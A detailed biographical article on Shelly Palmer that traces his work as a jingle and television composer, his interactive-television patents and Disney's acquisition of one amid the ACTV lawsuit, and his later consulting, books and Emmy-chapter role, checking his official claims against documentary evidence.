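# Shelly Palmer: from television composer to technology commentator and Syracuse professor

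## Music for advertising and television, from the 1970s to the 1990s

Shelly Palmer (Shelton Leigh Palmer) is a technology consultant, author and broadcaster who began his working life as a musician. He runs The Palmer Group, which advises large companies on technology, media and marketing, and is Professor of Advanced Media in Residence at the Newhouse School, which teaches media and communications at Syracuse University. He now writes mainly about artificial intelligence for business readers. In the 1990s, between the music and the consulting, he patented ways of linking television broadcasts to online services. Speaker bureaus and event organisers largely copy his official biography (the press kit and "about" page on his website), so their matching accounts of his career should be counted as a single source. For the music there is sometimes better evidence, such as a record label, a baseball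 schedule or another composer's memory of the job.

Palmer started performing at 12, playing clarinet, saxophone and flute at venues around New York in the 1970s, according to the introduction to his strategy+business interview, *The Next Pop Superstar Just Might Be a Robot*. He also experimented early with analog and digital synthesizers. He studied film and television directing and production at New York University, graduating in 1979. By his own account, a used synthesizer led him into writing jingles. No outside witness confirms this, but it is consistent with changes in the jingle business at the time.

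### The jingle trade

A jingle is a short tune, usually with words, that an advertiser pays for so that people will remember a product. Companies called jingle houses write and record these tunes to order, normally for an advertising agency, which supplies the idea. Herman Edel, an executive at the New York jingle house Music Makers, told the trade magazine U.S. Radio in 1960 that the agency knows the product and the advertiser's aims far better than outside musicians can. He also said that music will never rescue a bad idea, though it will improve a good one.

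Producing low-priced jingles was close to manufacturing. A firm called the Jingle Mill told U.S. Radio that each advertiser sent in a data sheet of selling points and named a style, such as a waltz or a cha-cha. The firm then used suitable music from its tape files or, if it had none, wrote something new. Its writers could turn out 15 to 20 commercials a day. A jingle with five voices and a 30-piece orchestra sold for as little as $68, which makes sense only because the firm could reuse the recording for other advertisers.

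The New York agencies of the early 1980s had far more to spend. University of Rochester's *You have to be a one-stop music shop* (2015) profiles a composer named Hall, who joined the staff of the New York music house Elias Associates in 1983 and stayed ten years. Hall could hire a 30-piece orchestra. Members of the New York Philharmonic would play five or six "jingle dates" (recording sessions for commercials) in a day before their evening concert. Software ended this by letting one person synthesize music that had required a room full of players. A young composer who already owned a synthesizer and knew how to use it was in a good position for this change.

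Composing was only part of the job. *Through the Jingle Jungle* (Karmen, 1989), a guide to the business by one of its best-known writers, aimed to teach newcomers how to negotiate a deal and prepare a production budget as well as how to write an effective tune. Palmer ran his own music and production company, SLP, named after his initials. He told strategy+business that he wrote music full time for many years, much of it background music for advertising, documentaries and long industrial films. He said the work required him to be "consistently good and occasionally brilliant."

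### Who wrote the Meow Mix jingle

Palmer did not compose the best-known tune linked to his name, the jingle for Meow Mix cat food, whose commercials feature a cat singing "meow" over and over. Online reference entries have credited him with the jingle, and one dates his work to 1970.

That date is impossible because, according to Meow Mix's own history, the original product was tested and approved for national sale in 1973, and the jingle followed in 1974. The history credits Tom McFaul of the jingle house Lucas/McFaul as composer, Linda November as singer, and Della Femina Travisano and Partners as the agency. Palmer's age is also a problem. If he was 12 when he started playing in the 1970s, he was barely 12 in 1970 and still a teenager in 1974.

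McFaul (2002) also described the job in *How The Pussy Learned To Sing*, in detail that would be hard to invent. He recalled that Ron Travisano, an art director and partner at the agency, had a few feet of leftover film of a cat that seemed to be talking. Travisano and his editor, Jay Gold, looped the film forwards and backwards until they had 30 seconds, and Travisano asked McFaul whether he could make the cat sing. McFaul took the film home and ran it on a Moviola, an editing machine with a small viewer. Composers who write to picture usually work with a click track, a steady recorded pulse that keeps the music in time with the film. The cat's mouth moved unevenly, so McFaul made his own click by banging a pencil on the machine in time with it, then wrote the tune to fit. Travisano added the "lyrics" as subtitles, with a bouncing ball, and McFaul suggested crediting him as lyricist.

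McFaul composed the Meow Mix jingle, and Palmer does not contest this. On the music page of his website, Palmer claims only a later digital version of the jingle and arrangements of it in several styles. The claim is believable, since the company has repeatedly commissioned new versions of the tune. It released an electronic dance remix in 2014, and R&B, country, heavy metal and Latin versions, among others, in 2019. Palmer's arrangements may be why one entry credits him with Meow Mix "jingles", in the plural.

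### "Let's Go Mets!"

The agency that had ordered the cat tune came to Palmer in the summer of 1986. The New York Mets were far ahead in their division of baseball's National League, and in July the advertising man Jerry Della Femina and two of his executives, Bob Sherman and Jon Olken, had the idea of giving the team a song. They also wanted a music video and a videocassette about how it was made, modeled on the documentary about Michael Jackson's *Thriller*. All of it had to be ready within weeks. In an interview for Kiner's Korner's *Do It! Do It! Do It! Again?* (2025), Palmer said of the agency, "They had already called every other composer in town."

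Some Mets players had already recorded a rap, "Get Metsmerized", on the day off after their opening game in April. According to Tweedie (2016) in *#Popups*, a feature from the National Baseball Hall of Fame, the club declined to promote it, it came out only in August, and about 120 of the first 1,000 copies sold. Professional musicians performed the second song, with the club's backing. Tweedie dates its writing, recording and filming to July and August, which agrees with Palmer's memory of the rush.

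Palmer wrote the song with Gregory Smith and Hal Hackady, though summaries of his career that call him its composer tend to omit the other two. *The Official Record Of The 1986 New York Mets!*, on the record-collecting site 45worlds, lists all three as composers of the 12-inch single and Palmer alone as producer. Vestron Records released the single under the artist name The New York Dream Team. The first side has a radio mix and an extended remix, and the second has highlights of the season narrated by the Mets broadcaster Bob Murphy. Tom Bernfeld, a studio vocalist with a gravelly voice, sang the lead. Palmer told Kiner's Korner that the line "Do it! Do it! Do it!" was for fans to yell into the upper deck, not to sing.

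Filming went less smoothly than recording. Palmer remembers that the first day's shoot fell through at 11 o'clock the night before because the club had forgotten to get clearance from the players' union. Then it rained hard. He credits Donna Miller, whom Kiner's Korner names as the director, with holding the production together. He says the celebrity appearances were his idea, taken from the *Ghostbusters* video. The New Yorkers who turned up to shout the title included Mayor Ed Koch, Tony Bennett, Howard Stern and the band Twisted Sister. Howard Johnson, the third baseman, enjoyed himself and got his part right on the first take. Ed Hearn, a reserve catcher, remembers a tired group with little interest in miming, and says he asked for an apple to juggle so there would be something fun to film. IMDb lists Palmer as himself in a 1986 short called *Let's Go Mets*.

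Accounts differ on the date of the premiere. Some, including Kiner's Korner, give 27 August, and others give 30 August. It could not have been shown at Shea Stadium, the Mets' home ground, on 27 August, because the team was in San Diego that day, beating the Padres in 11 innings. The Mets came home on 29 August to play the Los Angeles Dodgers. Faith and Fear in Flushing's *The Edge Of Heaven* (2006), a fan's memoir of the season, places the premiere that night, both at Shea and on Channel 9. This fits the schedule, since the game on the 29th was a night game on Channel 9, while the one on the 30th started in the afternoon and was broadcast on NBC. Tweedie's description, a late August game against the Dodgers, would fit either day. Channel 9 also carried the San Diego game, so an earlier television showing is conceivable, but the evidence strongly favours 29 August for the premiere at the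 stadium.

Palmer has also recalled that the Mets were 27 games ahead in July, but their lead never passed 16½ games that month and peaked at 22 on 10 September. They finished with 108 wins and 54 losses, 21½ games ahead of the second-place Philadelphia Phillies. The figure of 27 doesn't match their surplus of wins over losses either, which ranged from 30 to 36 in July. His underlying point, that an agency could safely plan a victory song by July, still holds.

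The song was a local hit. The blogger behind Faith and Fear in Flushing remembers hearing it on every pop station in New York, and bought both the single and the making-of cassette. In October the television programme *Friday Night Videos* ran it against "Red Sox Rock", a Boston fans' video, and viewers voted by phone at 50 cents a call. They chose the Mets by about 70 to 30.

The sales awards are much harder to verify. The usual claim is that the single went gold and the cassette triple platinum, and Kiner's Korner repeats this without giving a sales figure, a date or a certifying body. In the United States, the main certifying body is the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). It issued its first gold single in 1958, for sales of a million copies, according to Songfacts, and the threshold was the same in 1986. A million would be a remarkable total for a record about one city's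 baseball team. But record companies had been giving their own artists "gold records" since 1942, long before the official scheme, so the phrase does not necessarily mean an RIAA certificate.

The triple platinum award is probably the easier of the two to believe, even though it sounds more impressive, because videos need far fewer sales than records to qualify. On the RIAA's present scale, a long-form music video goes platinum at 100,000 copies, so a triple award would mean 300,000 cassettes, in a year when the Mets drew 2.77 million people to Shea. For now, though, the evidence for both awards comes only from people who took part.

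### News music

Palmer was also selling news music to television stations at about the same time. A local news music package is a set of recordings that one station uses throughout its news programmes. It is built around a "signature", a short run of notes repeated in different keys, speeds and instruments, so that someone in the next room can tell that the news is on and which channel it is. According to NewscastStudio's *Television News Music Packages*, a professional package contains hundreds of separate cuts, sometimes thousands. They include versions of the main theme timed to 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds, a sombre version for tragedies, and very short "stingers" for moving between items.

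A station can commission its own music package or license a syndicated one, which the producer promises not to sell to a competitor in the same city. A third kind serves all the stations in one ownership group. These categories overlap because producers sometimes license a custom package to other stations later.

WCBS, the CBS station in New York, seems to have commissioned the Palmer News Package, which then seems to have spread to stations around the country. The television archive TVARK's *2 News 5pm* preserves a 1986 WCBS opening that uses the theme, and describes it as one of the best known of its kind and still on the air at some stations. This is solid outside evidence that the package existed and was used beyond WCBS.

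Despite its name, Palmer's package is an arrangement of an existing theme from WBBM, the CBS station in Chicago. TVARK's *Channel 2 News at 10* dates the original to 1975 and describes another package built on the same notes, Frank Gari's "Enforcer", which WBBM was using in 1995. The signature, which is the part most people remember, therefore existed before Palmer started. He rescored it for a full set of newsroom uses, which is most of the labour in this trade.

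### Television themes and the ASCAP awards

A theme identifies a programme, as a musical signature identifies a station's news. It opens the show and often closes it. The composer may also write the underscore, the music beneath and between scenes. The production company pays the composer a fee, and the composer then earns a royalty when the programme airs, including repeats, so a short theme for a long-running show can provide income for many years.

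Palmer's best-documented television credit is *Spin City*, the ABC comedy about the staff of a New York mayor. IMDb lists him as composer on 100 episodes from 1996 to 2000, the first four of its six seasons. strategy+business also credits him with the theme for the morning talk show *Live with Regis and Kathie Lee*. IMDb's soundtrack credits for the film *Dudley Do-Right* (1999) offer some support, listing a "Morning Show Theme II" under his name. Regis Philbin's programme was called *The Morning Show* when it was local to New York, so the piece may well come from there. Palmer's own list of credits is the source for the themes he wrote for MSNBC, the cable news channel that opened in 1996. The strategy+business introduction also credits him with conducting the London Symphony Orchestra, without specifying when or in what.

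Palmer's official biography also lists awards from ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which collects royalties for its members when broadcasters and others perform their music. "Most Performed Television Themes" goes to the writers whose themes were performed most often on the air in the survey year, which favors shows that run five mornings a week. "Top Television Series" goes to composers who worked on the year's highest-rated series, whose popularity owes more to the cast and scripts than to the music. Both awards are good evidence that many people heard Palmer's work, but neither involved a jury comparing it with other composers' work.

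By then SLP was doing more than music. The ABC television network was what the company called its first "full service" radio client. Biographical entries say, without citing a source, that SLP wrote, cast, scored and delivered more than 150 radio spots a year for ABC's 213 affiliated stations. In the early 1990s, some years before Palmer closed the studios, the company hired more staff and began producing for CD-ROM, the World Wide Web and interactive television.

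## Patents for interactive television and the link to Disney, 1993 to 2011

While SLP was moving from music into CD-ROM and interactive television, Palmer began to patent his own ideas. He filed one application in 1993 and another, with a co-inventor, in the early years of the World Wide Web. Both address a problem with television commercials. Advertisers could not tell which viewers were interested, and interested viewers had to remember the product and look for it.

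Patents are stronger evidence than most of Palmer's official biography because they are dated and an examiner has to accept the invention as new, but they do not show that anyone built it.

### Answering a commercial by fax

On 1 August 1995 Palmer received his first patent, US 5,438,355, *Interactive system for processing viewer responses to television programming*. The patent put average viewing at 6.5 hours a day, all of it passive. To change this, Palmer proposed a console containing a small computer, a code reader and a fax receiver. It would sit between the cable converter or video recorder and the television set, so that every programme passed through it.

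The broadcaster hides a code in the picture signal to identify the programme or commercial on the air. Palmer's code goes in the vertical blanking interval, the short gap between pictures when the beam in an analogue television tube returned to the top of the screen. Broadcasters already used this gap for closed captions.

The console reads these codes as they arrive, but does nothing with them until the viewer presses a button. It then telephones a central exchange and sends two codes, one for the commercial and one for the console. The exchange checks that the console is valid, then looks up the household's details and whatever the advertiser wants to send interested viewers. It faxes this to the console, which prints it. The page might be a receipt for a purchase, a mail order form or a record of the viewer's vote in a poll.

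Palmer also allowed for the exchange to send a data file for the console to print, or to direct the viewer to a certain channel at a certain time. The code also survives recording, so the button would still work when the viewer played back a tape. Advertisers would learn who had responded and could post them brochures. They could also buy data on where users lived and what they had been watching.

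Palmer assigned this patent to Lawrence Lambert of Connecticut on 6 October 1995. After three more owners, it went in 2012 to RPX, a company that buys patents so that nobody can use them to sue its clients. The patent record also lists lawsuits in Delaware and Texas. Disney does not appear in the chain of owners, so any claim about Enhanced TV must depend on Palmer's second patent.

### A pager that opened web pages

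The second idea followed at once. *Apparatus and Method of Automatically Accessing On-Line Services in Response to Broadcast* (Palmer, 2011), the corrected version of the second patent, lists a document called "WebPager—Automatic Access With Existing Technology", dated 10 October 1995, four days after the sale to Lambert. On 30 October Palmer filed a provisional application, an inexpensive placeholder that secures a date if a full application follows within a year. He filed the full application exactly a year later, with Jason M. Palmer as co-inventor, and the patent office granted US 5,905,865 on 18 May 1999.

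Palmer and Palmer wanted to spare viewers from typing web addresses. According to *Apparatus and method of automatically accessing on-line services in response to broadcast*, a viewer who wanted a programme's website had to find a long address, enter it exactly, and do the same again for the next programme. The Palmers proposed sending the address to the computer by radio, over the paging network that delivered short messages to pocket beepers. The network reached almost everywhere, and some pagers could already pass their messages to a computer.

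Their main example is a pair of commercials, one after the other. Suppose that the first is for a car and the second for laundry soap. The station has already given a central office its schedule, with the web address that belongs to each commercial. As the car commercial begins, the following happens:

1. The central office asks the paging company to send out the carmaker's address, and the paging tower broadcasts it.
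2. A pager attached to the viewer's computer picks up the message and passes it along a cable.
3. A program on the computer, which keeps checking for messages, tests whether this one is a valid web address and saves it to the hard disk.
4. The modem dials the internet provider, if the computer is not already connected, and the browser opens the carmaker's page.

When the soap commercial starts, the tower sends the second address, and the soap maker's page replaces the carmaker's without the viewer doing anything.

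If the viewer clicks on the car page to read it, the program stops following the broadcast and keeps that page on the screen. It stores the soap address in a list, ideally with a short description, so that the viewer can go back to it. The inventors called the mode that follows the broadcast "auto-pilot" and the mode that stores addresses "history-stack". Without history-stack, any page a viewer was reading would disappear at the next commercial.

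The inventors wrote openly that the broadcaster "controls the Internet destination of the user's computer", which turns the machine into a "directed video kiosk". Advertisers could pay by the number of visits. Palmer's provisional text of 1995 lists "forcing users to log onto specific servers" among the uses. Radio gets special attention, which fits Palmer's background as a musician. While a song plays, the browser opens a page selling the artist's CD, and the page changes with the song.

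Pagers were the preferred way to send the address, but it could also be sent in the vertical blanking interval or over the internet. In the internet version, one browser window stays connected to the central office in the background and receives a stream of addresses, while a second window opens the pages. This is the arrangement in the patent closest to what Disney later did.

Others were working on the same problem. On 23 October 1995, a week before Palmer's provisional filing, Intel, NBC and several partners announced Intercast, which put web content itself into the vertical blanking interval. Linn (2003), in *Actv, Inc. and Hypertv Networks, Inc., Plaintiffs-appellants, v. the Walt Disney Company*, a court opinion discussed below, notes that this method had room only for stripped-down content and needed special hardware at both ends. A web address takes up far less space. In February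 1996 another inventor, Thomas Wolzien, applied for a patent on embedding online addresses in video or audio programmes. The WebPager document suggests that Palmer had his idea before the Intercast announcement, but several people reached similar answers within a few months.

### Enhanced TV and the ACTV lawsuit

Enhanced TV, from Disney's networks ABC and ESPN, synchronised a web page on viewers' computers with the programme on their television, so that they could play along with a quiz show, for instance. By the end of 2000 it accompanied *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* and both networks' prime-time football. Many people considered it one of the most successful interactive television projects until then, according to Next TV's *ACTV Claims Enhanced TV Patent*.

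That report was about a lawsuit that ACTV, a company with its own patents on linking television to the web, filed on 19 December 2000 in federal court in New York. Its executives told analysts that they had tried and failed to license their technology to ABC and ESPN. ACTV asserted claims from three patents, all of which required equipment for receiving and decoding a URL (uniform resource locator), the technical name for a web address. The case therefore came to depend on what counts as a URL.

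A full, or "absolute", URL gives the method of connection and the complete location of a page. A "relative" URL may give only a file name, which is enough when the computer already has the site's address, just as a room number is enough for someone already in the building.

Enhanced TV sent only file names. Rakoff (2002), in *ACTV, Inc. v. Walt Disney Co*, found that each name pointed to information on one of two Disney servers, so viewers never left Disney's sites, whereas ACTV's system was meant to draw on the whole web. The judge also held ACTV to what it had told the patent examiner to get its patents. It had said that an older invention, by someone named Knee, was fundamentally different because it did not supply website addresses. In May 2002 the judge gave Disney summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. ACTV said that it "disagrees strongly", according to Next TV's *ACTV Loses Disney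 Patent Suit*.

ACTV appealed, with Kenneth Starr arguing its case, and won. Linn, writing for three judges of the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that a URL in ACTV's patents is any reference that identifies where information is, which included Disney's file names. He also read the exchange about Knee differently, finding that ACTV had contrasted an address with raw data and had not discussed full and partial addresses. The court vacated the judgment and sent the case back. Meland (2003), in *Appeals Court Vacates Summary Judgment Favoring Disney in Patent Dispute*, reported the decision that October.

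Before deciding whether Disney had infringed, the lower court still had to work out which equipment in ACTV's patents did the receiving and decoding, and then compare it with Disney's.

### Disney's deal with Palmer

Disney approached Palmer while ACTV's lawsuit was under way. The evidence comes from exhibits in that lawsuit, which are listed by title only among the references at the front of Palmer's corrected patent. On 10 May 2001, less than five months after ACTV sued, Disney Enterprises wrote to Palmer about a "Consulting Agreement and Related Patent Transaction". In July it signed an agreement with SLP Productions for his professional services, and further letter agreements followed. One included Jason Palmer and Web Pager, Inc., the New York company to which the two inventors had assigned their application in February 1997. A Walt Disney Company cheque to SLP Productions, dated 26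 July 2001, was for $650,000.

The consultancy is well documented, but the patent side of the deal is less clear. Some accounts of Palmer's career mention a licence, but the titles do not show whether Disney took a licence, an option or something else, or how much of the money was for the patent. Web Pager did not assign the patent to Disney Enterprises until 18 June 2007. A licence or option in 2001, followed by a full transfer six years later, would fit these dates.

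An application to have the patent reissued followed on 18 May 2001, eight days after Disney's letter. Reissue corrects a patent that is defective because of an error, such as claiming less than the inventor was entitled to. The owner gives up the original, and the patent office examines a revised version, which cannot add anything new to the invention and expires when the original would have. An owner who wants broader claims must apply within two years of the original grant. The patent office had granted this patent on 18 May 1999, so the application arrived on the last day for seeking broader claims.

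The reissue took nearly ten years. The patent office issued RE42,103 on 1 February 2011, with 53 claims and Disney Enterprises as owner. Its abstract is more general than the original, which described "connecting a computer to electronic addresses in sync with" a broadcast. The new abstract describes directing computers to communicate with a "data service", using addresses that correspond to the programming. It also changes "on-line service" to "data service, such as a web site" and adds a final sentence saying that the computer may be directed to display the service's content. The reissue lists only Shelton Palmer as inventor and gives no reason for omitting Jason Palmer.

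The changes to the claims matter more, since the claims define what a patent owner can stop others from doing. One original claim required the address to come from a paging system. In the reissue, the same claim covers any "address transmitter", and the pager has moved to a separate, optional claim. Some of the new claims resemble Enhanced TV much more closely than a pager wired to a computer does. They describe a television showing a programme while a computer fetches the matching information, with the address sent separately from the programme.

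Palmer's patent may also have been useful to Disney, which was arguing in court that ACTV's patents were invalid. A June 2001 report by an expert, Immanuel Freedman, included charts comparing claims from two of ACTV's patents with Palmer's. Lawyers commonly use such charts to argue that a claim was not new. Both Palmers gave written declarations and, in March 2002, depositions (sworn testimony out of court). The exhibits included notebook pages and the WebPager document of 10 October 1995. American law at the time favoured the first person to invent something over the first to file, so papers like these could decide a dispute.

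This suggests that Disney's side wanted to use Palmer's work against ACTV, but does not prove it, because the list does not show which side hired Freedman. Neither decision includes a ruling on the argument. Rakoff dismissed Disney's challenge to the patents as moot after finding no infringement, and neither his order nor the appeal opinion mentions Palmer.

### Who invented the technology behind Enhanced TV

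Palmer's official biography calls him the "patented inventor of the underlying technology" for Enhanced TV. He is certainly a patented inventor, but the rest of the phrase could mean either that his patent covers what Enhanced TV did or that the people who built Enhanced TV worked from his invention. The first could be true without the second, because a patent can cover a product whose makers have never heard of the patent.

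There is a reasonable case that Enhanced TV used the patented invention. In the patent, a computer separate from the television receives references in step with a programme and fetches the matching pages. Enhanced TV, as the judges described it, did much the same. It used file names rather than full URLs, but that does not clearly put it outside the patent, since Palmer and Palmer wrote that the address need not be a URL and could even be a telephone number. Still, neither ACTV ruling decided whether Enhanced TV fell within Palmer's claims, and the appeal court interpreted only ACTV's claims. Disney's purchase of the patent does not settle the question either, because a company in a patent dispute has good reason to buy a related patent whether or not it uses the invention.

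The second claim is much weaker. Enhanced TV was on the air by December 2000, and the earliest documented contact between Disney and Palmer is the letter of May 2001. Disney said in 2000 that its staff had developed the system independently. A company accused of infringement would be expected to say this, so the statement would count for little without other evidence.

Disney's own patent, *System and method for enhanced broadcasting and interactive* (US 7,409,700), provides better evidence. Its priority date, the date from which the patent office judges whether an invention is new, is 3 November 2000, more than six weeks before ACTV sued. The patent dismisses earlier systems that steer a browser from page to page during a broadcast, because they "only deliver website addresses" and let the viewer only read, watch or listen. Palmer's patent describes a system of this type.

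Disney's alternative was to send small pieces of computer code to a program hidden in a page that the viewer's computer had already loaded. During a quiz show, Disney sends a fragment consisting of the letter "q", a question and four possible answers. The program uses the "q" to identify the fragment as a question and puts the text into a ready-made layout, changing only that part of the screen. Each fragment can carry a time stamp, and the computer keeps its clock matched to the broadcaster's, so it can hold an early fragment until the right moment. This helps when the internet connection is slow or irregular. Viewers can no longer answer once the contestant on television has answered or run out of time. The system also keeps score and lets friends set up a private group with a password and its own rankings.

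In his 1995 text, Palmer mentioned using his invention to take viewers to interactive game sites in time with a broadcast, but he did not explain how a game would work. Disney's patent sets out the rules, timing and scoring that let viewers compete with the contestants on *Millionaire*.

The two patents overlap somewhat, however. Disney's code fragments can also tell the browser to fetch a new page, and the service that Rakoff examined sent file names, which are closer to Palmer's addresses than the phrase "code fragments" suggests. Disney's patent also cites both of Palmer's, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because it cites well over a hundred others, and applicants must disclose earlier work that might affect their case.

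Palmer co-invented an early method of linking broadcasts to web pages, and Disney hired him and later bought the patent. There is no good evidence that Disney built Enhanced TV from his design.

Enhanced TV also won an Emmy in 2004 for the enhanced version of *Celebrity Mole Yucatán*, an ABC reality contest. Palmer may have worked on the programme under the 2001 consulting agreement, but his part in the award is unconfirmed.

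## Consulting, books and broadcasting, 2001 to 2021

Disney hired Palmer in 2001, around the time he gave up studio work. According to biographical entries, he closed the SLP studios that year and founded a consultancy, Advanced Media Ventures Group (AMVG), with Lydia Loizides in 2005. Neither date has good independent support. SLP Productions was still signing agreements with Disney in July 2001, so if anything closed that year, it was probably the studios and not the company.

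Loizides's part in AMVG is also unconfirmed. MediaPost's *Lydia Loizides*, an author profile on an advertising news site, describes her as a serial entrepreneur and chief executive of a coaching company, and does not mention AMVG. But she and Palmer were both active in the New York chapter of the National Academy of Television Arts and Sciences (NATAS), one of the bodies that award Emmys. NY NATAS's *Advanced Media Committee* lists Loizides as chair of a committee that, according to biographical entries, Palmer also led.

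### From AMVG to The Palmer Group

AMVG existed by March 2010, when the National Association of Broadcasters announced Palmer as a speaker at its Las Vegas trade show and listed him as managing director of AMVG, an "advisory and business development firm" (NAB, 2010). He still had that title in about 2013, according to Small Business Advocate's *Shelly Palmer*, a guest profile from a business radio programme.

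By October 2014 he was trading as "ShellyPalmer". That month Landmark Ventures (2014), a New York firm with an investment banking group, announced a joint venture with him to advise clients on mergers, financing and partnerships. Palmer became managing director of its digital media group. The partners also pooled their events, including guided tours of CES, the annual consumer technology show in Las Vegas, and of its mobile phone counterpart in Barcelona. A series of breakfasts carried Palmer's name, as did invitation-only dinners in four cities.

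The name The Palmer Group came into use between that announcement and about 2017, when strategy+business interviewed Palmer as the firm's chief executive. The magazine's introduction said he had run it "for the past decade", which is roughly right for the business, though the name was newer. In 2018 the Paley Center for Media's event page *Best of CES 2018* described the firm as offering strategic advice, technology and business development, with a special emphasis on machine learning and data.

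The firm seems to have had a small permanent staff. Palmer told strategy+business that the number of people working for him changed daily with the work, and that he used shared offices such as WeWork. Good programmers were hard to hire because they wanted to be free to move to a better-paid job. He tried to attract them by hosting meetups and asking his coders to spend an hour or two each night on open source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. He said he had stolen the idea from Facebook, whose open source work gave it a free recruiting and training programme.

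In the author's note to his article on the joint venture, *Landmark Ventures and ShellyPalmer Join Forces*, Palmer named Unilever, Travelers, AstraZeneca, Ford, GE, Fox, Meredith, Viacom, Condé Nast, Clear Channel and Verizon as clients. The note does not specify what he did for any of them or when, so each could have hired him for a single workshop or on a long retainer. His consultancy for Disney is much better documented. Some of the companies were also close to his work as a commentator. Fox's New York station was putting him on the air at the time, and a technology commentator has to discuss companies like Verizon.

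### *Television Disrupted*

In 2006, the academic and professional publisher Elsevier released Palmer's first book, the 248-page *Television Disrupted: The Transition from Network to Networked TV*. York House Press, a smaller firm, published a 275-page second edition in 2008.

The subtitle depends on two senses of "network". A television network such as ABC supplies a schedule of programmes to local stations, which broadcast them to everyone in their area at once, so viewers have to plan their evenings around the schedule. Channels are scarce, so the few companies that control them decide what people can watch, and they charge advertisers according to estimated audience size.

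Networked television reaches viewers over a data network, such as the internet, on any device that requests it. This changes distribution because viewers can choose when to watch as well as what, and producers no longer need a channel to reach them. It changes advertising because each device requests its own copy, so the distributor can tell which household is watching and send different commercials to neighbouring homes. Palmer had been working towards this since his first patent application in 1993.

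In December 2008, the year of the second edition, Palmer returned to the subject in an 11-page white paper hosted by the network equipment maker Cisco. *Video Distribution Strategies in a Broadband-centric Future* (Palmer, 2008) begins with consumers and sorts their viewing into kinds of experience, starting with "video snacks".

The general forecast was right. Netflix began streaming in 2007, between the two editions, and in May 2025 streaming accounted for more of Americans' television viewing than broadcast and cable combined for the first time, according to the ratings company Nielsen. But the prediction was not daring by 2006, because people at the top of the industry already expected the change. Peter Price, then president of NATAS, described a move to "images on screens anytime, anywhere" in Next TV's 2003 report *Interactive Wins New Emmy Categories*. In late 2005, eWeek reported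 that Apple had sold more than a million video downloads in under three weeks.

In the strategy+business interview, about a decade after the first edition, he explained more fully how media companies make money. He said they have three business models: "I pay, you pay, someone else pays." The consumer pays with a subscription or with personal data, the media company bears the cost itself because the audience is worth having, or an advertiser pays for access to that audience. Cable television used all three, since subscribers paid a monthly bill, watched commercials and gave up data about their viewing. Palmer thought that successful companies would combine the models. Netflix, which had built its streaming business without commercials, later moved in this direction by adding a cheaper plan with them in 2022.

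Palmer also saw why the advertising side would be slow to settle. Agencies need to make a profit, media companies want the highest price for each ad view, and brands want to sell more goods. Consumers want everything to be free and to work on every device, which Apple and Google have no reason to provide. The older kind of advertising has lasted longest in live sport, where a broadcaster can still sell a commercial that reaches tens of millions of people at once.

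By the time of the interview, he was worried about how personalized selection was affecting audiences. He argued that newspaper readers used to know their paper's bias and would sometimes come across something new, whereas an algorithm shows people what it predicts they will respond to. He expected this to become "a huge problem" and said he did not know what would end it.

### The later books

Palmer's later books are much shorter. *Overcoming the Digital Divide* (York House Press, 2011), a 136-page guide to using social media and digital tools to change careers, probably began as *Get Digital*. In a speaker biography from about 2010, WICT, an association for women in the cable industry, listed *Get Digital* as a forthcoming book from a different publisher about reinventing oneself and one's career. York House Press published the 152-page *Digital Wisdom* in 2012 according to bibliographic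 listings, or 2013 according to Palmer's biographies of the period.

*Data-Driven Thinking* (2016) is a 65-page e-book of essays on using data to make decisions. Palmer told *strategy+business* that "How do we increase sales?" is too vague to answer with data. A marketer with good data, he said, might instead ask for the last day of the year on which the Home Depot in Danbury, Connecticut, can sell a barbecue grill at full price. Weather forecasts, stock levels, past sales and the number of cars in the parking lot would help answer this. A company that knew the date could cut its advertising, hold a sale or send the unsold grills somewhere warmer.

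Palmer wanted companies to treat data "like cash" and to keep a profit and loss account for it. First-party data is what a company collects about its own customers, and second-party data is another company's first-party data. Third-party data comes from firms that gather records from many sources and sell profiles of individuals. It is less accurate but fills gaps. Palmer said a company that had a person's name and email address could get their Social Security number from a partner, then buy details of their mortgage and estimate how much they had to spend. He presented this as a business opportunity, but the example could also serve as a warning about privacy.

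He was more cautious about the algorithms. A pilot can take over from an autopilot at any moment, he argued, but the only way to correct a complex algorithm is to stop the whole system, recalibrate it and test it again. He also feared what he called "digital monoculturalism", in which thousands of executives rely on the same five companies' systems and absorb biases that nobody outside those companies can see. The Palmer Group had tried automation on its own archive of 5,000 videotapes. Free video recognition software labelled a few of them about as well as an intern would, and Palmer said he planned to use it on thousands more without employing anyone for the job.

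*Blockchain – Cryptocurrency, NFTs & Smart Contracts* (2021) is a 59-page executive guide. Digital Living Press published both it and *Data-Driven Thinking*. The press is very likely Palmer's own imprint, because his television and radio programmes were also called "Digital Living", but no company record confirms this.

A biography from the marketing association MMA Global calls *Blockchain* an "Amazon #1 Bestseller". Amazon ranks books in many narrow categories and updates the rankings often, so a book can lead a small category after selling a modest number of copies in a day. Without a category, date or sales figure, the label shows only that the book briefly led one category. *Shelly Palmer*, his Newhouse School profile, credits him with five books, which is correct if the count includes the two e-books but not the second edition of *Television Disrupted*.

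### President of the New York chapter

Palmer was president of the New York chapter of NATAS, though the same university profile calls him a past president of NATAS. The chapter's board of governors elected him unanimously in May 2007, according to NY NATAS's *National Academy of Television Arts & Sciences, NY (The Emmy® Awards) Elects New Officers* (2007). He succeeded Jane Hanson, a television host, and still held the post in March 2010. The chapter's list of presidents places the television reporter N.J. Burkett after him.

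The national academy is a separate level of the organisation. It has a national office and 19 chapters, and the chapters elect members to a board of trustees that sets policy for the whole organisation, as NY NATAS explains. Palmer also sat on the national academy's executive committee in about 2013, according to the Small Business Advocate profile.

The mistake is easy to make because the national office is also in New York, so "NATAS, New York" can look like an organisation followed by its address. MediaPost's *NATAS Taps Shelly Palmer As President* (2007) left the chapter out of its headline and described the New York body as the one that awards the Emmys. NY NATAS itself adds to the confusion by starting its list of presidents with Ed Sullivan, who was the first president of the national academy. Leading the chapter for the largest television market for about three years or more was a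 substantial job, and Palmer's biographies from around 2010 described it correctly.

### The Advanced Media Emmys

Palmer was helping to run national Emmy awards four years before he became chapter president. In July 2003 he and Marty Yudkovitz, co-chairs of the Advanced Media Technology Awards committee, announced two new awards for interactive television and new media for the National Television Academy (2003), as NATAS then called itself. The awards joined the academy's long-established Technology and Engineering Emmys, which honour inventions and equipment more than programmes.

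One award was for technology, such as a companion website, that enhanced a programme made for ordinary broadcast, cable or satellite viewing. The other was for work designed for newer forms of delivery, including on-screen programme guides, DVDs, two-screen applications and video games with a broadcast component. Entry cost $200 and an industry panel judged the submissions, according to the recording magazine Mix.

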